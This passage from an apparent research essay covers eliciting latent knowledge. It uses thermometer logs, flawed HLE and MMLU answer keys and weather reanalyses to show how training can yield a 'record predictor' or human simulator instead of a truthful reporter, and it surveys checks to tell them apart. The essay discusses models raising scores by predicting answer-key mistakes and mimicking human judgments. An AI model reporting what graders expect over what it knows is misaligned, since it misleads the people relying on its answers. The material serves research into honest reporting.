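| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
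| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If only the changed questions affected its overall score, they make up about 26% of all questions. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models with published figures, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

The repairs narrowed some gaps between the models but did not change their order. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 5.6 points to 3.5. The auditors used models' answers to find flaws and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the new keys may still be biased towards those answers.

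Some repairs are also debatable. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. One question was about the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round the two calculations differently. Zhai and colleagues changed this to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who measured the rate on real hardware might well defend the original answer.

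The flaws matter more now that models score higher. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 74.2% on HLE with tools, according to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement. If correct answers failed to match 26% of the keys, a perfect reporter would score 74%. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because some repairs only fixed notation and the tested models matched between 8% and 20% of the original keys on the changed questions. The uncertain questions could lower it. Either way, part of any further gain on the original exam could come from predicting its mistakes.

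HLE's makers anticipated this. Scale Labs says that models will begin to hit a "noise ceiling" on the original questions and that researchers can then move to HLE-Rolling, a version cleaned up over the past year with help from outside experts. Another refined set, HLE-Diamond, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026. Neither set appears to have a public error rate, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining 32% comes from the model's mistakes.

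The way HLE chose questions helps explain its high error rate. It accepted a question for human review only if several leading models failed to match its key. A model that correctly answers a question with a wrong key fails to match the key, so that question passes. Of more than 70,000 submissions, 13,000 passed. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys and no model ever matched one, all 3,500 would have passed and made up 27% of the questions that reached reviewers. ImageNet-Hard has the same weakness because it collects pictures that classifiers got wrong.

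Other audits also found wrong keys, at lower rates in exams without such a filter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 HLE physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school statistics exam had wrong keys, while two other exams with 48 such questions had none. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The study found wrong keys for 63 questions, or 1.2% of the total, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the resolved cases.

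Audits that start from disagreement between models and the key can miss errors that the models have learned, as can the relabelling of ImageNet by Beyer and colleagues. *Beyond Accuracy* flagged a question for review only if at most one model matched its key, so it could have missed the wrong keys that would raise a record predictor's score.

Wrong keys can be avoided. *VeRA* (2026) used programs to generate new versions of mathematics problems together with their answers. An expert audit of 220 found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. However, about a quarter of the 2,299 candidates for harder problems failed the first audit, though most could be repaired. The method also works only for questions whose answers a program can compute.

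### Small errors and unpredictable ones

The smaller an error is, the more data training needs to detect it. By the formula above, the number of readings needed is 16 times the variance of e divided by the square of the offset. For an offset of 0.1 °C, that is 6,400 readings, or about nine months of hourly data. For 0.01 °C, it is 640,000 readings, or 73 years at a single station. An engineer with ten years of data from one thermometer could safely ignore the smaller offset, but one with data from a thousand stations that all share it could not.

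Christiano and colleagues argue that if a training method would produce the truthful reporter from perfect data, it should also do so from data with sufficiently few errors. They estimate that if training the truthful reporter takes only 10,000 examples, it can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. With a billion examples, the rate would have to be around one in a billion. Even MMLU's 1.2% error rate is over a hundred times too high for the 10,000-example case.

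But only predictable errors count towards the limit, and the HLE results are reassuring on this point. On the changed questions, models matched the original keys at most a fifth of the time and the repaired keys about half the time. They evidently gave the answer they had worked out far more often than the one in the original key. Zhai and colleagues stress that the flaws are not random, since wrong answers dominate in biology and formatting faults in computer science. But even if a biology key is likely to be wrong, a model cannot predict from that which wrong answer it contains.

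HLE is also unfavourable to a record predictor, because its makers removed the questions whose keys earlier models could match. An ordinary exam may contain more predictable mistakes, such as misconceptions its author shared with many other people. Conventions are even more predictable. One HLE question asks how long a metal part will last under repeated loading, and the answer depends on the maximum number of load cycles. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* notes that the key uses ten million, while one million is an equally standard choice. A model that learned which conventions such question writers use would score higher without knowing more about metal.

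Christiano and colleagues suggest two ways to stay within the limit. One is to make training need fewer examples, though some methods could favour the human simulator, for instance if the reporter shares too much machinery with the part of the AI that predicts people. The other is to look for the few examples that cause training to produce the human simulator. Researchers can estimate how strongly each example affects the reporter's answers, then discard the most influential ones or relabel them more carefully.

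This second method suits rare mistakes, like the mornings in Ethiopia when ERA5 was too warm, but not a constant error like the warm thermometer's.

### Counting only clear mistakes

Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with an alternative and penalising the answer only if a person is confident that it is worse. This avoids penalising an answer merely for differing from what the person would have said.

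This works well for conventions. On a picture of a desk with a monitor, neither "desk" nor "monitor" is clearly worse, so a truthful reporter isn't penalized for choosing the label that the search engine did not. The metal-fatigue question would accept an answer based on either number of cycles. In both cases the record predictor loses its advantage because the grade no longer rewards an answer just for matching the record.

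A tolerance can do the same for a thermometer. Suppose the model can work out the air temperature almost exactly, the thermometer's random error is 0.1 °C, and the grade penalises only answers more than 1 °C from the log. If the true temperature is 20.0 °C and the log shows 20.5 °C, both values pass as answers, but so does 21.2 °C, which is further from the truth. The wider the tolerance, the less a model can learn from the grade, and within the tolerance the grade does not favour the truthful reporter over the record predictor.

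Reporters that answer in probabilities are also hard to grade. If a reporter gives the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the vault and the diamond stays, the reporter was not necessarily wrong. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing one complete possible outcome from the AI's model and asking the reporter about that outcome, in which the diamond either is or is not there.

The suggestion fails where people are confident but mistaken, because even a lenient grade then penalises the truthful reporter. Whoever wrote the question about speculative decoding had a reason for the original answer key and would presumably have marked "exactly 1" as clearly wrong. ImageNet's workers confidently accepted "passenger car" as the label for a school bus.

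Christiano and colleagues therefore also propose training an AI critic to point out how a person's judgment might be wrong. The person can then withhold judgment, which reduces the training data but does no harm. They think the task is fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and the person's judgment, because it can find where the two differ. If the critic's objection were "the staff replaced this thermometer in March", the engineer could check it. It is less clear what happens when she cannot check the objection. Developers would then have to reward the critic for objections that people find convincing, and those judgments have their own systematic errors.

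### Whether honest answers are simpler to learn

Training is more likely to produce some models than others. If honesty is the simpler way to answer questions, a network might learn it first and keep it. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* reports that many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected something like this from sufficiently capable models.

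For the thermometer, the truthful reporter is indeed simpler. A record predictor needs everything that the truthful reporter knows about the weather, plus the date of the replacement and the size of the offset. A rough way to compare them is to count bits, as if training chose the model with the shortest total description of itself and of its errors on the log. Suppose the truthful reporter starts 100 bits ahead, which is generous for one date and one number. If e follows a bell curve, each reading costs the truthful reporter

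b²/(2σ² ln 2) = 0.25/(8 × 0.69) ≈ 0.045 bits

more than the record predictor, where σ is the standard deviation of e. The head start is gone after about 2,200 readings, or three months. For an offset of 0.1 °C it would last a little over six years. Simplicity can therefore protect the truthful reporter from small errors for a long time, but not from a larger error in a long record.

When people do the labelling, training may favor a reporter that mimics their answers over an honest one. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem with Christiano, argues in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that an honest reporter needs a complete dictionary from the AI's internal statements to ordinary language, while a mimic only needs to find the internal statement "the person would answer X" and repeat X.

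However, an AI that models people well must already represent a great deal about how they use language, and the honest reporter could reuse that information. Hubinger thought this might make honesty as simple as mimicry. If the AI models people as collections of neurons, it has no ready-made account of what their words mean for the reporter to reuse. If it models how they reason in words, that account may include their mistakes, and a reporter that reuses all of it will repeat them.

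Hubinger also examined schemes that would train an honest reporter and a mimic together, on the condition that the two agree. In one version, they had to agree only on questions that the person understands. A network could easily satisfy this condition by modelling a person who understands nothing. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to that version.

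In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, invited proposals for favouring the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, along with counterexamples to the main ideas. In the example behind one idea, a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The thief doubles in speed with each attempt, and on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames, so the video shows nothing odd. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could therefore penalise sudden changes in the answers when the AI's internal state has barely changed.

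The counterexample is an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

These counterexamples describe AI systems that could exist, since the aim was a method that works even in the worst case. They do not show that trained networks behave this way. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students often answered better than their teachers, which suggests that pretrained models have some tendency towards correct answers. The experiments do not show how long that tendency would last if the models were trained on millions of predictable human errors.

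### Asking for the temperature and the log

If a model can represent both the temperature and the log, the engineer could ask it about each separately: "What will the thermometer show at noon?" and "What will the air temperature be at noon?" She would grade only the first answer against the log. The log contains no error about what the thermometer showed, so the highest-scoring answer is also the true one, and the grading gives the model no incentive to report 20.5 °C as the air temperature.

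The difference between the answers is itself useful because it points to a possible error in the record. If the model predicts that the air will be at 20.0 °C and the thermometer will show 20.5 °C, this implies that the thermometer reads half a degree too warm, which someone with a better thermometer can check. A developer could likewise ask a model for both the right answer to an exam question and the answer in the key, then send an expert the questions where the two differ.

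But nothing now grades the model's answer about the air. A network with two outputs could match the log perfectly with one and produce any value with the other. WeatherNext Cyclones gave a separate, stronger wind for each storm only because its developers had a second record to train that output on. The engineer has no second record, so she has to hope that the model has learned elsewhere what "air temperature" means.

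That hope has some basis for language models, which are trained on text about thermometers and their faults. But people usually write "it was 20.5 °C at noon" when they mean that a thermometer showed 20.5 °C. A model that learned from such sentences might treat the two questions as the same. It is even more likely to do so if raters or automatic graders checked its answers about temperature against logs during earlier training.

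*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early test of whether a model that gives wrong answers still represents the right ones internally. The researchers trained language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that read an answer from the network's internal activity. The probes, especially those on the middle layers, usually gave the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings.

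So learning to reproduce errors doesn't have to erase knowledge of the facts. But the experiment was easier than the engineer's problem, because its designers knew the right answers and the name "Bob" marked exactly where the errors began. A model trained only on the warm thermometer's log has never had a prompt for which the correct temperature earned the better grade.

### What agreement with later observations rules out

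Forecasts avoid some of the trouble with answer keys, because nobody has to write the key in advance. Suppose a model forecasts the next day's noon temperature every day for years, and on average its forecasts match the log exactly. Does this show that the model is a truthful reporter? The table gives the average difference between the forecast and the log for three kinds of reporter.

| Reporter | Accurate thermometer | Thermometer 0.5 °C too warm |
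|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 0 °C | −0.5 °C |
| Record predictor | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| Reporter that is always 0.5 °C too cold | −0.5 °C | −1.0 °C |

If the model's reports match the log on average, the model may be a truthful reporter with an accurate thermometer, or a record predictor with either thermometer. If the engineer learns from another source that the thermometer reads half a degree too warm, a long run of agreement becomes evidence against truthfulness, because a truthful reporter would have averaged half a degree below the log. If the model's reports do average half a degree below the log, the model may be truthful and the thermometer too warm, or the thermometer may be accurate and the reports too cold.

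The same applies to any forecast that people check against a biased source, including questions that settle by a disputed reading of the rules.

Even so, a model that predicts Tuesday's reading on Monday cannot have memorised it, and it cannot have earned its score by persuading a rater, since no rater judged its reasoning. If it scores well and cannot influence the thermometer, it must know a great deal about the weather, because the weather causes nearly all the variation in the log and the thermometer's fault causes very little. A model that predicts the record well therefore has most of the knowledge that a truthful reporter would need.

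Agreement with the record can also limit how wrong the answers are, if people know how wrong the record can be. If the thermometer is never off by more than 1 °C, a forecast that matches it is within 1 °C of the air temperature, whichever kind of reporter produced it. If 5% of an exam's answer key is wrong, a model's true accuracy is within five percentage points of its score. The rival in the earlier example scored 97.1% and was right on at most 94.1% of the questions, while the perfect reporter scored 95.0% and was right on all of them.

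That is good enough for many purposes, such as deciding whether to wear a coat. But half a degree may matter a lot to a farmer who needs to know whether a night will fall below freezing, and a small scoring error may matter a lot to a developer choosing between two models whose scores differ by two points. We have no such limit for the camera in the diamond vault, so a reporter could predict every frame correctly and still be wrong about whether the diamond is there.

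## Checks that separate the quantity from the record

An engineer cannot tell from the log alone how much of it is temperature and how much is thermometer error, so every check needs outside information. That information can come from a better instrument, other records with different faults, a change of instrument, or a few trusted labels.

### Calibration, and what vouches for the reference

The simplest check is calibration. The engineer hangs a reference thermometer beside the station's and compares their readings. Both hang in the same air, so the air temperature cancels:

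station − reference = station's systematic error − reference's systematic error + random error

If the reference is accurate and the random part of the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, 16 pairs of readings give the half-degree offset with a standard error of 0.05 °C. She should repeat this at night and in strong sun, since the offset may change with the weather.

If the reference also reads half a degree too warm, the difference is zero and the station's thermometer passes the check. She could check the reference against a better one, and so on, but this chain of checks has to end somewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the official definition of the kelvin now fixes the value of a physical constant. Building an instrument that meets such a definition takes a lot of theory, which people tested with earlier instruments.

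In a 2004 book, the philosopher Hasok Chang asked how anyone started measuring temperature before there was a thermometer to trust. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, begins with thermometers that all show 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water but disagree in between. When one filled with mercury shows 50, one filled with alcohol shows 44 and one filled with water shows 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, you would already need to know the temperature.

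In 1772, Jean-André De Luc compared thermometers filled with different liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. When he calculated 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, the mercury thermometer showed 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. He concluded that mercury was best. But his calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and John Dalton later rejected that assumption.

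In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault settled for a weaker test, which was whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. This required no theory of heat, only the assumption that an object has one temperature at a time. Mercury thermometers failed, because two made from different glass differed by 6.5 °C near 350 °C. Air thermometers passed, staying within about 0.3 °C of each other up to 340 °C even when he filled them with air of different densities.

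Regnault's test showed that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct, as Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Regnault also found that an air thermometer and one filled with a different gas disagreed by almost 3 °C near 320 °C. If both types had passed the test, he could not have used it to decide which to believe.

Agreement between instruments is stronger evidence when they work in different ways. In Siberia in the 1730s or 1740s, Johann Gmelin's mercury thermometer showed −120 °F (−84 °C) because its mercury had frozen. A second mercury thermometer would have frozen too. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with a thermocouple, which uses the electric current from a heated or cooled junction of two metals, and got −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree.

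The modern value is −38.8 °C, so all seven instruments read between one and two degrees too low. They were also less independent than they seemed, because Pouillet had matched the thermocouple to an air thermometer.

High temperatures gave a more extreme case. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his scale put the melting point of soft iron at 23,665 °F. Other methods gave 3,988 and 3,902 °F. Chang argues, in a passage the NYU notes quote, that these methods were each as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Their agreement was enough to justify rejecting Wedgwood's figure, but iron melts at 2,700 to 2,900 °F, so both were still at least 1,000 degrees too high.

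Thermometry improved anyway, which Chang explains by "epistemic iteration". People start with instruments they have some reason to trust, use them to build better ones, and then use those to find faults in the originals. People trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct that sense. The NYU notes stress that Chang offers this as an account of progress, not as a proof that the result is true.

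When two instruments disagree, at least one is wrong, but their agreement is evidence that they are right only to the extent that their faults differ. Two mercury thermometers in the Siberian winter can agree on the wrong temperature because mercury freezes at about −39°C. Two AI models trained on the same log can likewise agree because both have learned its errors.

### Three labellers and no answer key

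With three labellers, their agreement can be turned into an estimate of how accurate each one is, without anyone knowing the right answers. Suppose each item's true label t is +1 or −1, equally often. Labeller 1 is right with probability p₁, whichever the true label is, so we can write the label as t × s₁, where s₁ is +1 when the labeller is right and −1 when wrong. The average of s₁ is

a₁ = p₁ − (1 − p₁) = 2p₁ − 1

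which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one who guesses. Now multiply the labels that labellers 1 and 2 give the same item and average the product over many items. Since t² is always 1, the truth drops out:

E₁₂ = average of (t × s₁)(t × s₂) = average of s₁s₂

If the two labellers' errors are independent once we know the true label, this average is a₁a₂. The other pairs give E₁₃ = a₁a₃ and E₂₃ = a₂a₃, so

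E₁₂E₁₃/E₂₃ = a₁², which means a₁ = √(E₁₂E₁₃/E₂₃)

We take the positive root because we assume labeller 1 does better than chance. For accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the a values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the averages are E₁₂ = 0.48, E₁₃ = 0.32 and E₂₃ = 0.24. Someone who saw only the labels could calculate √(0.48 × 0.32/0.24) = 0.8 and correctly conclude that labeller 1 is right 90% of the time.

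Now suppose labellers 1 and 2 share a habit. On 1,000 items they still make 100 and 200 mistakes respectively, but they both mislabel the same 80 items, instead of the 20 expected by chance. This raises E₁₂ to 0.72.

| Labeller | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, 1 and 2 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 66% |

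The formula treats errors shared by labellers 1 and 2 as accuracy and gives labeller 3 a lower score for not making them. If labeller 1 were an AI model that had learned labeller 2's mistakes, the method would give it a higher score for predicting the record rather than the quantity.

Three labellers give three averages and three unknowns, so the averages usually can't reveal the problem. An exception would be E₁₂ rising above 0.75, because the estimate of a₁ would then exceed 1, which is impossible. A fourth labeller can reveal the problem because, when all the errors are independent, E₁₂E₃₄, E₁₃E₂₄ and E₁₄E₂₃ must be equal, each being the product of all four a values. If the fourth labeller is right 75% of the time, all three should be 0.096, but the habit shared by labellers 1 and 2 raises the first to 0.144.

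Adding more labellers does not reveal a mistake that they all make. Suppose a convention flips everyone's label on a random tenth of the items. Both signs change in any product of two labels for the same item, so the products and the estimates stay the same. The formula still gives labeller 1 an accuracy of 90%, though the true figure is now 82%.

Social scientists face this problem when they use language models to label texts. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) combines three or more imperfect labels and corrects the statistics that researchers calculate from them. Some texts are hard for every model, so the method requires errors to be independent only among texts with the same true label and the same observed features, such as length or difficulty.

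For example, suppose three models always label the easy half of the texts correctly, and each is right 70% of the time on the hard half, independently of the others. Each model's overall accuracy is 85%, but applying the formula to all the texts together gives 88%, because the models' errors all fall in the same half. Applying it to each half separately gives 100% and 70%, which average to the correct 85%.

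Egami and Shin advise researchers to use models from different families and vary the prompts, and they provide a test for shared errors that uses more than three labellers. They acknowledge that working without trusted labels requires a stronger assumption about the errors. If every model calls a school bus a passenger car, sorting the pictures by their features only puts the school buses into a group on which the models agree perfectly.

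### Three instruments and no reference

Earth scientists use the same idea for measurements under the name *triple collocation*. They take three records of the same place and time, such as winds from a satellite, a buoy and a weather model. If the three use the same scale and have independent random errors, then

variance of record 1's random error = V₁ − C₁₂C₁₃/C₂₃

Here V₁ is the variance of record 1, and C₁₂ is the covariance of records 1 and 2, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Suppose the air temperature has a variance of 25 and the first thermometer's random error has a variance of 1. Then V₁ is 26 and every covariance is 25, so the formula gives 26 − 25 = 1, the variance of that thermometer's error.

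The method does not detect a shared offset, because adding half a degree to every reading changes no variance or covariance. The average difference between two records shows how far apart their offsets are, but not which record is right. In *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025) simulated wind records and gave the reference record an offset of up to 10 metres per second, which made almost no difference to the estimates of random error. The method can therefore estimate random error despite an offset, but a badly biased record can still have a very low estimated random error.

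Shared random errors do affect the result, as they do with labels. If the second thermometer's readings contain all of the first one's random error, C₁₂ rises to 26 and the formula gives the first thermometer an error of zero. Balasubramaniam and Ruf explain that the method treats the variation two records share as the truth and adds the difference to the third record's error. In one of their simulations, the calculation failed once two records' errors had a correlation of about 30%.

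Real records often depend on one another in this way. Balasubramaniam and Ruf compared about two million matched wind measurements from three satellite systems and the ERA5 reanalysis. ERA5 takes in the winds from two of those systems, and the developers of the third used ERA5 to calibrate it.

In *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026) used triple collocation to evaluate a neural network that estimates winds from the movement of clouds and water vapour in satellite images. The other two records were weather balloons and the US weather agency's satellite winds. They note that ERA5 would not have been independent, because it incorporates both. The network was more accurate than the agency's winds by about 0.5 metres per second in the water-vapour images but less accurate in one infrared band.

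However, the network had been fine-tuned on balloon winds. It was tested on two months left out of training, so it could not have memorised the balloons' random errors in those months. But if balloon winds have errors that vary with the weather, the network could have learned that pattern, and triple collocation would count the shared error as accuracy.

A fourth record gives some protection here too. According to NASA JPL, four records provide ten variances and covariances, with eight unknowns if all errors are independent. Researchers can use the two extra values to estimate some of the shared errors, provided they assume which records share them. Researchers using this approach found correlated errors in the soil-moisture readings of two satellite sensors, AMSR-E and ASCAT. All of this also assumes that each record increases linearly with the true value. Without that assumption, the data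 give only upper or lower limits on the errors, according to *Nonparametric triple collocation*.

### Changing the instrument

If the model's inputs include the date, the engineer can also test it directly. She gives it the weather from a day when the air was at 20.0 °C and asks for the air temperature twice, once with a date just before the staff replaced the thermometer and once with a date just after. Replacing the thermometer did not change the air, so a model that reports the actual air temperature should give the same answer both times.

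| Model | Answer with the earlier date | Answer with the later date |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C |
| Record predictor that can see the date | 20.0 °C | 20.5 °C |
| Record predictor that cannot tell the thermometers apart | 20.2 °C | 20.2 °C |
| Predictor of the new thermometer's readings, whatever the date | 20.5 °C | 20.5 °C |

This test needs far less data than a comparison with the log because the weather is identical in both questions and so adds no random variation to the difference between the answers. The engineer needs to know when the staff changed the thermometer, but not the true temperature. She should also run the test on stations that kept their thermometers, because the model may have a good reason to change its answer with the date, such as the season.

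A model that fails this test has learned something about the instrument, but one that passes may still be wrong. The third model in the table learned the average offset from a log with 60% old readings and 40% new ones. The fourth gives a steady answer that is always half a degree too warm. Training a model to pass the test could easily produce the fourth model instead of the first. The test also misses any error that the old and new thermometers share.

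The same test would work for other records. A developer could ask a language model how many jobs US employers really added in June 2025, and vary only whether the prompt says the answer will be judged against the first release or the revised figure. A hospital could ask a model about the oxygen in a patient's blood and vary the make of oximeter. But the varied detail must not be evidence about the true value. If a hospital uses one make mainly in intensive care, the make suggests how sick the patient is, and a truthful model should change its answer.

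Even when an instrument has never changed, researchers can still model how they think it works. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, did this for diabetes, which is more likely to go undiagnosed in people without health insurance. They modeled the disease as unobserved and its diagnosis as depending partly on insurance. They could not determine the size of that dependence from the survey data, so they took it from public health research. Where little is known about the size of the error, they recommend trying a range of values to see how much the predictions change. If the predictions barely change across all plausible values, the exact value is not needed.

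### A weather model that predicts instrument readings

Some new weather models take the instrument as an input by design. ECMWF's GraphDOP learns from satellite and station readings without any reanalysis. It turns recent readings into an internal map of the atmosphere, moves that map forward in time, and predicts what a given instrument will read, given the time, the place and, for satellites, the viewing angle. *DAWP* (Gong, Fei and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach with satellite readings alone and gives the biases of reanalysis as one reason for it.

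GraphDOP therefore explicitly predicts records, but it has to predict many different records from one internal map. A faulty sensor affects only its own readings, unlike a storm, which affects the readings of every instrument that observes it. This difference can push training to store the weather in the shared map and the sensor's errors in the part of the model that produces that sensor's readings.

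In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each of the model's forecasts would change if a particular input reading changed slightly. Early in training, the forecast of air temperature twelve hours ahead on Kerguelen, an island in the southern Indian Ocean, hardly depended on satellite readings of microwaves from the air a few kilometres up. By the end of training, it clearly depended on them, most of all on readings from west of the island, where the wind comes from.

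Laloyaux and colleagues also looked at forecasts for a storm that reached Ireland in November 2022. The one-day pressure forecast depended mostly on water-vapour readings from just west of Ireland, where the storm was. For the two- and three-day forecasts, the important readings were further west. Nobody had programmed the link between these satellite readings and surface pressure. They conclude that GraphDOP combines satellite and station data into one representation of the atmosphere, though they call part of their interpretation speculative.

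This is good evidence that the model has learned about weather and not just each instrument's characteristics. It does not show that the shared map is free of instrument error, because a model that predicts instrument readings must also represent the weather. A sharper test would hold the input readings fixed and change the type of sensor whose reading GraphDOP predicts. Even then, the closest GraphDOP comes to predicting air temperature is predicting what a weather station would read, so if all stations read too warm in strong sun, its forecast would also be too warm.

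### Testing against records left out of training

A model that has learned a record's errors should score better against that record than against other records. Hurricane forecasts from models trained on ERA5 showed this when researchers compared them with the storm archive. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, made a broader comparison for India and its summer monsoon, testing seven AI weather models, including GraphCast, GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS, against both ERA5 and 458 of the Indian weather service's ground stations.

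The average errors for surface temperature and wind in 2022 were 15% to 45% larger when measured against the stations than against ERA5. For forecasts about two weeks ahead, they differed by a factor of about two.

Part of this gap would exist even if ERA5 were perfect, because a station measures one point and a forecast averages over a grid cell. If the mismatch between the two is random, a mismatch 0.6 to 1.05 times as large as the forecast error would raise the total error by 15% to 45%. But a mismatch of fixed size should matter less as forecasts get worse, and Gupta and colleagues found that the gap grew with longer forecasts. Something else must also contribute, but the comparison does not show what.

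The record each model matched best is more informative. Six of the models learned mainly from ERA5 and had their lowest errors against it, at least for short forecasts. The seventh, Aurora, learned from sixteen data sets, including ECMWF's operational forecasts, and had its lowest errors against those forecasts. GraphCast, which had also been fine-tuned on the operational forecasts, matched ERA5 best up to a day ahead and the operational forecasts best beyond that.

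A second record can't simply be treated as the truth, because it can have errors of its own. Throughout the monsoon, three of the models predicted slightly more rain than the Indian gauges recorded. Gupta and colleagues think the gauges are the most likely cause, since wind and splashing make them miss some rain and there are too few of them in places. But the models also predicted more light showers and fewer heavy ones than the gauges recorded, and their mix of light and heavy rain closely matched ERA5's. Wind and splashing would not obviously explain that pattern, so the models may well have learned it from ERA5.

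A record that developers left out of training can still share errors with one they trained on. ERA5 draws on station reports, so a faulty thermometer at an Indian station could introduce the same error into both ERA5 and the test data.

### Spending trusted labels on disagreements

Trusted labels are expensive, but there is little alternative when all the cheaper records may share a fault. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, who worked on this problem at Facebook, note in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) that methods for correcting biased labels without trusted ones depend on assumptions that people usually cannot verify.

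To choose between two reporters, an expert should look at the cases where they give different answers. On the earlier exam of 1,000 questions, the rival outscored the perfect reporter by predicting wrong keys. If the rival is right on the ten wrongly keyed questions where it did not copy the key, the two reporters disagree only on the 59 questions where their marks differed. The rival is marked correct on 40 of these under the key, but an expert who worked out the answers would mark the perfect reporter correct on all 59.

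She would not have to do them all. If the two reporters were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, a reporter named in advance would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right in all of ten randomly chosen disagreements. If she instead picked questions at random from the whole exam, she would have to work through about 170 to find ten disagreements.

This method compares reporters but does not measure how accurate they are. The questions on which they disagree are unusual, so a reporter's accuracy on those is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest. To estimate overall accuracy, the expert also needs to check a random sample of the questions on which the reporters agree. If she checks 100 of those and finds no mistakes, the error rate among them is probably below 3%. Egami and Shin describe methods that combine such samples with cheap labels, as long as researchers know how likely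 each item was to be chosen.

Checking some agreements also matters because two record predictors trained on the same answer key will agree on most of its mistakes, and an expert who looks only at disagreements will never see those questions. The method can pick out a truthful reporter only if the candidates include one, or at least one whose errors differ from the others'.

The expert also has to be able to work out the answer. She may need a day and a good library to answer an exam question. But when only the AI system can answer a question, such as what happened to the diamond while every camera showed it in place, she may have no evidence except the reporters' answers.

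Finally, the expert may share the mistake, for instance because she learned from the same textbook as the person who wrote the key. A second expert with the same training may then agree with her, and the three-labeller formula would rate both as highly accurate. Only a source independent of the textbook, such as an experiment or a computer-checked proof, could show that they were wrong.
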